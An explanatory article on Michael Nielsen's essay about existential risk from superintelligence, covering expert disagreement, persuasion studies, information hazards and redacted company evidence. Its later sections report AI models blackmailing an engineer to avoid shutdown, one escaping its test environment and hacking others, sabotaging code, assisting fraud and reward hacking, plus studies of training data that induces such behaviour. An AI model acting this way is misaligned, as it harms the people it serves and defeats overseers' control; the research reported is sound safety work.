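# Michael Nielsen's "Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence" and its persuasion paradoxes

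## The essay and the disagreement it tries to explain

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* is a long essay by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen about whether AI systems far more capable than people could end humanity, and why well-informed people disagree so widely about the answer. Nielsen became known for his work in quantum computing, where he and Isaac Chuang wrote the standard textbook, and later wrote an introductory book on neural networks, the technique behind present-day AI. He published the essay on 18 September 2023, while at the non-profit Astera Institute, and made minor revisions ten days later.

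Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that can quickly learn to far outperform a capable human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen considered GPT-4, a leading model at the time, well short of that. An existential risk, which he shortens to "xrisk", is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

The essay is written as an imaginary interview. An unnamed questioner raises objections Nielsen had heard in many real conversations, and he answers them. He first tried to write a conventional essay or paper, but gave up because he thought those forms imply more confidence than most discussions of the subject deserve.

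Nielsen believes that ASI poses an existential risk large enough to take very seriously, though he has no strong feelings about its size beyond that. He expects ASI within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow development intervenes. He worries even about an obedient ASI, because it would greatly amplify what its users can do, and he thinks the knowledge needed to cure diseases can't be separated from the knowledge needed to build weapons. He is not habitually pessimistic. He grew up with predictions of overpopulation and nuclear war, saw many of the direst ones fail, and concluded that pessimists often confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For years he hoped that the worry about ASI would fade in the same way.

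### Probability of doom

People who work on AI often state their level of worry as a single number, their "probability of doom". Nielsen refuses to give one and calls the concept "badly misleading", because the outcome depends on choices humanity can still make, which could render doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The phrase began to annoy him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it as though their own decisions didn't affect the outcome. He grants that it works as marketing, since a high number from a respected scientist makes others stop and ask why.

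In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that people sensibly put odds on outcomes that depend heavily on what they then do, such as whether their country will win a war or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals. The same reader thought complacently low estimates do real harm, because someone who assumes things will probably be fine has little reason to change course. Another reader sided with Nielsen for a different reason, arguing that two people can name the same number while disagreeing about how soon ASI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe.

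The economist Ezra Karger, who studies forecasts of such risks, makes a practical case for numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people who argue about policy already rely on forecasts, mostly without stating them, so it is better to have the figures in the open. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raises another objection to the single figure. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and that one probability hides how much ignorance there is. Suppose one face of a die certainly bears a star and three others might. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you should be that a star will come up, but four in six if asked whether one could.

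Nielsen's complaint applies most strongly to an unconditional probability of doom. It applies much less to a conditional one, because a probability of doom "if AI companies carry on unimpeded" makes the choice explicit. Nielsen uses conditional estimates himself. He puts ASI a few years to a few decades away, provided that no major war, disaster, restrictive policy or change of attitude gets in the way.

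### The alignment dilemma

If outcomes depend on choices, a worried engineer might choose to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Nielsen sees a dilemma here. Concrete alignment work may be the only route to safe systems, and it lets researchers test their ideas on real machines. But it also makes AI more useful, which speeds up its development. Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay was easy to goad into saying terrible things, and Nielsen argues that AI would have stayed a minor news item if ChatGPT had behaved the same way. ChatGPT was presentable because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers concerned with safety pioneered this technique, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Other groups can also take the ideas behind a safe system and build one with different guardrails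 (the measures that stop an AI system from helping with dangerous requests) or with none. In 2023 Nielsen described himself as "genuinely torn".

By 2025 he was much less torn. In his April talk *ASI existential risk* (2025) and a postscript from June, he called alignment a "subsidiary goal". The main goal is a world that can survive the power ASI confers, whoever or whatever wields it. Alignment is like arm strength for swimmers, who should build it if they are weak but will swim badly if they train nothing else. He argued that companies will pay for alignment anyway because their customers want it, so he advised people to work on what the market neglects, such as governance, new institutions or a slowdown. He also said that many people doing alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he added that he had never so desperately hoped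 to be wrong.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, disagreed. In Nielsen's paraphrase, Byrnes argues that if a single ASI is going to end up dominant, the outcome depends entirely on whether that system is aligned, so alignment has to be the goal. Others who put alignment first add that better institutions and defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned ASI could protect people permanently. Nielsen answers that alignment work has so far hastened the arrival of a dominant ASI, though he thinks it has probably also made one less likely, and he admits that the question is "genuinely very complicated". Much depends on whether there will be one ASI or many, which nobody knows. Nielsen's confidence that the market will supply enough alignment is also open to doubt, because a method that keeps a chatbot acceptable to customers may not control a system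 cleverer than its makers.

### Two tribes

Byrnes and Nielsen at least agree that the danger is real. Many experts don't, and this wider split puzzled Nielsen. He compares it with how physicists came to accept time dilation, the prediction of relativity that a moving clock runs slow. As a teenager Nielsen thought the idea was obviously wrong, and he accepted it only because he couldn't explain a great many facts without it. Physicists in general settled the question remarkably quickly. Nielsen says AI experts today are roughly where physicists would have been if they had split into one tribe that believed in time dilation and another that didn't. The experts change their minds about small things, but on the large question only their friends seem able to persuade them, so people fall back on "vibe and tribe".

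In 2023 Nielsen listed power and self-interest among the things that decide people's positions. Two years later he rejected short-term self-interest as the main explanation. He argued that many people who worry about the risk have given up fortunes to work on safety, and that sceptics have as much interest in staying alive as anyone. He attributed the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions, though he still thought money and status pull people towards optimism.

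Time dilation is a hard standard for AI researchers to meet, because physicists could measure clocks, while nobody can yet run an experiment on an ASI. Nielsen's 2025 talk makes a fairer comparison, with early climate science. Early in the twentieth century, Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the climate, because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus followed only in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen says thinking about ASI is still at the toy-model stage.

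Both comparisons rest on a distinction between a plausible story and a well-tested model. A story only has to be coherent. Nielsen points out that science fiction is full of faster-than-light travel that sounds reasonable but would cause severe problems in the actual universe. With a model, a scientist can calculate something that might turn out false, such as how far a clock on a fast aircraft will drift from one on the ground, and then check it. Nobody can do that yet for the claim that ASI will destroy humanity, or for the claim that it won't.

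In 2023, Nielsen found the arguments both for and against existential risk weak. He said he could find no work arguing that ASI brings only ordinary, manageable risks that was as deep as the best books on the other side. He often found ridicule instead. In 2025, he complained that much writing about catastrophe is bombastic and treats a good narrative as fact, and that many sceptics look for small holes in the case for risk without having studied its best form. He first suspected that the people involved were simply doing poor work, but came to think the difficulty lay in the problem itself. His three "persuasion paradoxes" are reasons why strong evidence about ASI is intrinsically hard to present, whichever side is right.

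### How often people change their minds

Nielsen's impression from reading and conversation was that few people change their minds on the large question. Several groups have tested something close to this, most thoroughly in April and May 2023, a few months before his essay. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe that test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven people who were worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that might divide them less. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

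At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worrier gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

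Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the near term do not explain much of it either. Answering one of the best questions the participants found, whether independent testers would detect dangerous abilities such as self-replication by 2030, would on average close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the rest to worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the record of cleverer species wiping out others. When the two groups considered a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, their estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

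Both groups said they would learn a great deal if their own peers changed their minds. That sounds like Nielsen's diagnosis of "tribe", but the researchers favour a kinder reading, that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, the study can't show how common changes of mind are among experts in general. But a separate tournament had a similar result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

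Scholars are stubborn about other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had done joint research with an opponent reported whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said they had, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave some version of "it's complicated". The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. So a standoff over ASI is weak evidence that something specific to ASI is causing it.

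In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested a much lighter intervention. He surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary magazine article about AI. Agreement with nine statements about AI risk did not shift significantly, though only 87 people continued past the reading. Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research, so he suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the correlations are modest, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project remained unconvinced after learning the arguments thoroughly.

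People with less at stake in the debate do change their opinions, by small amounts. Scott Alexander reported an early trial on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). More than three thousand readers were assigned, by the last digit of their birth date, to read one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated control essay. Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of that rise remained a month later. There was no clear difference in effect among the four essays.

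AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher poll of Americans, in which reading a single argument raised the average probability of doom by about 1.3% and 65% of respondents did not change their estimate. In an earlier round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Respondents also found a dummy argument about AI making music more compelling than most of the real ones, so small changes in surveys like this may be mostly noise. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) has far better data, from three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point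 scale.

The largest recent shift in estimates followed a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour in which Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and Kestin raised objections. The mean estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the study, so we can infer little about the public from the average. Nielsen would expect the contrast between newcomers and experts, though ten experts is a very small sample.

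He allows one exception to his rule, which is that concern often grows gradually as the risk comes to seem more concrete, even without decisive evidence. Campaigners' message tests fit this, although they measure what motivates people rather than what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people, and jobs and children were the strongest. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) responded well to a sequence that began with present harms, then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised catastrophe. Similarly, the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were unmoved by theory but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their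 estimates.

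## When a convincing account of catastrophe is itself dangerous

Sceptics who ask for something concrete are making a fair request. Nielsen's first persuasion paradox is that, on this subject, it could be dangerous to give them what they want. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The most direct argument that humanity could go extinct is a detailed description of how it would happen.
2. More detail makes the argument better.
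3. More detail also makes the path easier to follow.
4. So nobody should make the best version of the argument.

Nielsen uses the example of an antimatter bomb. Physicists can make antimatter only in minute quantities and at great expense, so it is easy to dismiss the suggestion that an ASI might find a cheap recipe for such a bomb. Instructions that readers could check for themselves would settle the matter, but they would also let almost anyone build one. Even showing that antimatter was a little easier to make than people had assumed would strengthen the case for worrying while bringing the bomb closer. Nielsen compares this to being asked by your boss to make the case for firing you, a task you have good reason to do badly. He had recently heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He understood the frustration, but called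 the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, and a convincing path to extinction would be an extreme case. People can warn about many information hazards without revealing the dangerous part. A bank can announce that thieves have learned to open a certain type of safe, and its customers will probably believe it even if the bank doesn't explain how. Nielsen's case is harder because the dangerous part is also the best evidence. The hazard exists only if the information is true, since a recipe that doesn't work gives nobody a weapon. People whose scenarios wouldn't work are therefore freer to describe them vividly than people who have found a real danger.

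### Arguments and blueprints

In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter called the paradox a false dichotomy, saying that a good argument is far less detailed than a basic blueprint. Another accepted the paradox but thought being specific makes catastrophe only slightly more likely.

Whether the first commenter is right depends on what the sceptic doubts. Many doubts are about motives and politics, and people can answer those in full detail. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen imagines a sceptic who says that nobody really wants the world to end. He replies with the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that grew to more than 10,000 members, some with scientific expertise, and whose leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. Learning this doesn't make readers any better at making weapons. Neither does learning how companies might drop their guardrails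 or governments might react too late, which is why a scenario like *AI 2027* can describe both in such detail.

Doubts about technical feasibility are harder to answer safely. Nielsen's imagined sceptic also asks whether the engineered virus in his scenario could exist. Nielsen answers only in general terms, saying that nobody knows for sure but there is a considerable chance. A stubborn sceptic will want more, and each more convincing answer comes closer to a design for the virus.

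Researchers can give some evidence of a danger by reporting a result and its cost while withholding the content. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. Even without the model's answers, the price is a strong argument that people can easily remove the guardrails on such models.

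But a hint can be dangerous too. Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen calls the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark in a 1974 book, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. Taylor had revealed only that a simple method existed, which made it worth looking for.

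As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from either design, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Knowledge is most dangerous to share when people already have everything else they need. Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", his name for a simple and cheap way to end humanity. The first paradox applies fully to such a recipe, because a lack of materials or skill would stop nobody. It applies much less to stories in which an ASI takes over by itself, because readers can't do what the ASI does. The author can therefore describe it fairly freely.

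### What silence is worth

Critics can fairly complain that the paradox protects a claim from refutation, because anyone can say that the details are too dangerous to share, whether or not they know any. Nielsen accepts part of this complaint. He presents the paradoxes as holding whichever side is right, so none of them is a reason to believe in the risk.

In a footnote, Nielsen makes the narrower claim that the lack of a concrete scenario isn't an especially compelling argument against warnings about ASI, because people have good reasons not to write such scenarios down. He thinks it would be a reasonable argument against a warning about a meteor strike or a natural pandemic.

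A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a path to extinction exists in twenty of a hundred possible worlds. Where a path exists, experts have a 50% chance of having found it, so they have found it in ten worlds.

If experts always publish what they find, the public hears about the path in those ten worlds. A path also exists in ten of the other ninety, so someone who hears nothing should lower their estimate from 20% to about 11%. If experts keep quiet nine times out of ten, the public hears about the path in only one world. A path exists in nineteen of the other ninety-nine, so the estimate falls only to about 19%. If experts never publish, it stays at 20%.

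So Nielsen is right that silence is weak evidence against the risk when people have reason to keep quiet. But in this example silence can never raise the estimate above 20%, because nobody can publish a path that doesn't exist. It is therefore a mistake to treat the lack of a published scenario as a sign that the truth must be terrible. Silence is also weak evidence when a path is hard to find. If the experts had only a one in ten chance of finding it, silence would lower the estimate only from 20% to 18%, even if they published everything.

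Unlike silence, an open refusal to explain is a form of testimony. Taylor said that he knew a simple method and wouldn't describe it, and he had designed enough bombs for people to take his word seriously. How much such a refusal should count depends on the speaker's record and what the speaker stands to gain.

### Warnings with parts left out

Scientists have sometimes published a specific warning without making matters worse. A mirror bacterium, still hypothetical, would be an engineered copy of an ordinary one, with all its molecules replaced by their mirror images. Some scientists believe that immune defences would fail to recognise it and that it could cause a mass extinction. Researchers had been pursuing basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. In 2024, Nielsen recounts, many of them explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly abandoned the work.

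This goes against the first paradox but fits the second, that a strong warning may prevent what it predicts. The scientists could be specific without giving instructions for making the organism, because they were arguing about what it would do once it existed. They were also among the people best placed to make progress towards one, so they could decide to stop at the same time as they gave the warning. The warning might also have told somebody with bad intentions that the idea was dangerous, but that risk was easier to accept while nobody could yet make the organism.

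Nielsen (2026) faced the same choice in *Which Future?*, the text of a talk he gave at Astera that January. He left out a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. All of it was public knowledge and it had made the talk more concrete, but he saw "no good reason to collect and present such details in public". Collecting them can be dangerous because discoveries that are only moderately worrying on their own can combine into something much worse. He expected critics to call him vague if he left the details out and irresponsible if he included them.

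The published essay lost less than the paradox would lead us to expect. Nielsen had wanted a second example of people stumbling on unsuspected destructive powers, but the first, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that exploded with two and a half times the expected force, makes the point well enough without it. So in this case, at least, the commenter was right that a good argument needs far less than a blueprint.

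Companies also withhold evidence, and their motives are harder to judge. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for existential risk because AI that improves AI could bring ASI much sooner. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

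Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see little of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Nielsen's paradox applies here too, because publishing the best evidence that AI research is speeding up might speed it up further. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

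The redactions that keep useful information from other developers also protect Anthropic's business, because those developers are its competitors. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. She called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy instead. White's stated concern about accelerating other developers may well be sincere, but a company that cared only about its lead would have made the same redactions.

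There is some evidence that confidentiality hid more than trade secrets. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same report, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Anthropic left these doubts out of the public version, though it is hard to see how a competitor could have used them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

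Secrecy can also make it harder to reassure people. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of an earlier jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models, quotes the company's explanation. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited human researchers rather than AI. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

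Cryptography allows a closer comparison, because Anthropic has published some attacks and withheld others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with AI's help. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that does protect the internet. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

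These flaws are far from an existential risk, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public. But they show that a warning can be useful without including its evidence. People who believe this one can respond by moving to newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics. The companies also gave outsiders a reason to believe them by moving up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They probably wouldn't take on that much work if the flaws weren't real, although the announcement also advertised how capable their unreleased models were.

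The public couldn't judge how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the same agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The notices may be consistent, but only someone who knew the details could tell.

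### Convincing people without telling them how

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, concedes that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument for a threat. He recalls that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt more than an intuition about nuclear weapons. They explained which materials would undergo fission, how this would lead to an explosion and what American institutions should do. Nielsen tells the story to show how high the standard is, but it also suggests a way to avoid his first paradox. Szilard and Einstein made their case privately to a president, whereas the paradox is mainly a problem for people who have to convince the public.

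METR's work at Anthropic follows the same approach, with outside experts in place of the president. The public has to trust that the experts are competent and independent, and that the company showed them everything relevant. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing. Granting Byrne's request for a confidential copy would add readers who answer to voters.

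Access to secrets can also distort the judgement of the people who have it. Nielsen cites Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on what happens to officials who receive secret information. At first they feel foolish for not having known it. Then they think everyone without access is a fool, and in the end they can no longer learn anything from outsiders. Nielsen suggests this may be happening at the leading AI companies. It could also happen to their reviewers.

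Tiered access lets more people check the evidence. Everyone can read the conclusions and a general account of the work, but only people who pass a check of their identity and purpose can see the sensitive data. Wittmann and colleagues used this approach for a 2025 paper in *Science* on DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders for custom DNA to catch dangerous ones. Several groups can examine the data and may find mistakes that a single reviewer would miss. The public still has to trust whoever decides on the requests, who might turn away awkward critics or let in someone careless.

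Sometimes people can show that they have a dangerous ability without handing it over. A post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack like the one on the HAWK signature scheme is very easy to verify. Anyone can run the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. If the code were too dangerous to share, its owner could keep it private and forge signatures on messages picked by a sceptic, who would learn that the attack works but not how. Less complete attacks, such as the one on AES, are much harder to check. A computer-checkable proof may help, but the post warns that human experts often still have to check that the theorem is worded correctly.

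Cryptographers have a more general tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is which.

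In his 2026 talk, Nielsen mentions physical versions of such proofs for nuclear inspections, and encryption that would let suppliers screen DNA orders privately. He is interested in them as ways to monitor dangerous technology without giving the monitors too much power. They would help less in an argument about extinction, because a proof needs a precise statement and "this plan would end humanity" isn't one. Its truth depends on biology, politics and how people would respond, and nobody can test it on request. Someone might prove that they can break a particular cipher, but the public would still have to trust that breaking it would lead to catastrophe.

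## Warnings that change the outcome, and minds we cannot predict

Nielsen's second persuasion paradox is that the stronger an argument for existential risk is, the more likely it is to avert the catastrophe it describes. This difficulty would remain even if someone found a safe way to convince the public, because people who believed the warning would act on it.

Nielsen asks readers to imagine that somebody had published a convincing argument in the late 1930s or early 1940s that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build and use them. His real example is climate change, where people changed what they did as scientists came to understand the problem better. In the years before his essay, the use of renewable energy typically grew by about 15% a year, while fossil fuels grew by a few per cent at most. Comparing these rates slightly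 overstates the warning's effect, because renewables started from a much smaller base. Nielsen also grants that fear of warming was only one reason for their growth.

In a 1946 report that Nielsen cites in *Which Future?*, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, by making nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too. The reaction would spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. They calculated that the losses would always be larger, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

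Such caution was wise. Eight years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would stay inert. It reacted, so the bomb exploded with much more force than they expected. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen.

### What is lost when people listen

If the 1946 calculation had shown that the air would burn if anyone set off such a bomb, cancelling the bomb wouldn't have made that conclusion false, just as pouring away a bottle of poison doesn't show that it was safe to drink. Heeding a warning can make it false only if the warning is an unconditional forecast, such as "the air will burn by 1960".

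The sociologist Robert Merton described the problem with unconditional forecasts in 1936. A public prediction about society becomes part of the situation it describes, and people may respond in ways that make it false. One of his examples was Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged workers to form unions that slowed the decline. Merton later called such a prediction a suicidal prophecy, and others call it self-defeating.

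Nielsen's second paradox is therefore a bigger obstacle to being proved right afterwards than to making an argument. If someone persuades the world not to build ASI, nobody will find out whether it would have been fatal. The world will also give up whatever good ASI would have done, and Nielsen accepts that humanity could lose a great deal by slowing AI if people like him are wrong.

The same problem makes it hard to learn from old warnings, because when a predicted disaster never comes, the prediction may have been wrong or people may have acted on it. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen says many people dismiss the risk from ASI because it reminds them of earlier panics, such as the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. But programmers spent years fixing software before 2000, and the Montreal Protocol largely dealt with the ozone hole. We can be confident the ozone warning was sound because chemists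 worked out how certain gases destroy ozone and then measured the damage, but nobody has comparable measurements for ASI.

This paradox is consistent with Nielsen's claim that a detailed argument can create the risk, because people respond differently to the same argument. A published path to extinction might persuade governments to ban a technology and also teach one person how to use it. Which effect matters more depends on how many people could follow the path. Only a few governments could have built the bomb in Nielsen's example, and their leaders would have died with everyone else, so publishing the argument would have been fairly safe. But with a recipe for ruin, one reader with bad intentions would be enough to make publication a disaster.

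### Believing a warning and carrying on

A warning that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere is unusually easy to act on, because the first country to use the bomb would gain nothing. Nielsen expects ASI, by contrast, to bring real benefits early, so for some time the people who worry will seem wrong. Investors will put far more money into making AI more capable than into the kinds of safety that nobody can sell. If a company stops, a competitor might just take its place.

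The history of the atomic bomb shows how little one person's change of mind can achieve in a race. Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. According to Nielsen, Rotblat knew that leaving wouldn't affect whether the Allies built one. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences he helped found, which helped governments agree on nuclear treaties.

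AI developers respond to some warnings. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes did very harmful things in fictional tests, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company concluded its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and hadn't prepared models to act on their own with tools such as email. Anthropic broadened the training, and Claude Opus 4.5 then scored zero for harmful behavior on the same tests.

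This is Nielsen's second paradox on a small scale. Anyone who ran the blackmail test on the newer model might think the original warning had been exaggerated. The episode also shows how a response can remove the evidence of a danger while leaving much of the danger in place. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations very like the tests. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

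We can't infer much from this case about whether a company would act on a warning if doing so hurt its position in the race. Customers don't want an AI that blackmails people, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to fix the problem, and the fix didn't require it to stop building more capable models.

### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

Merton is better known for the opposite effect, which he named the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once.

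Warnings about ASI might work in this way by attracting the wrong audience, because anyone who learns that a machine could take over the world also learns that it would be very valuable to own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that ASI would probably kill everyone, began his career trying to build it. Transformer's *Book Review* of his 2025 book says his warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating" to some of those who heard them.

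The other possibility is that writing about treacherous AIs influences the models trained on it. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, which is called pretraining. They then train it further to be a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. If the pretraining text is full of treacherous AIs, a model that is told it is an AI might continue the pattern and act treacherously itself. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, but he told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

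Hu, Wright and colleagues had already produced this effect on purpose. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), they trained versions of Claude on invented articles and blog posts about Claude itself. Some said that Claude constantly "reward hacks", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Others said that it never does. None of the documents demonstrated cheating, but the model trained on the documents that said Claude reward hacks cheated more. Even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour mostly removed the effect.

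In a much larger experiment that followed, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

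The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a harmful one that would serve an AI's own interests. They had based the added documents on some of these situations and kept the rest out of training, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

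| What the model read | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about bad AIs had surprisingly little effect, adding six percentage points where the documents matched the test and nothing elsewhere. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so even the 51% score isn't evidence of a preference for misbehaving. The low score after filtering is better evidence that ordinary talk about AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, and a model that has read almost nothing about AI may not have learned why the harmful option would be tempting.

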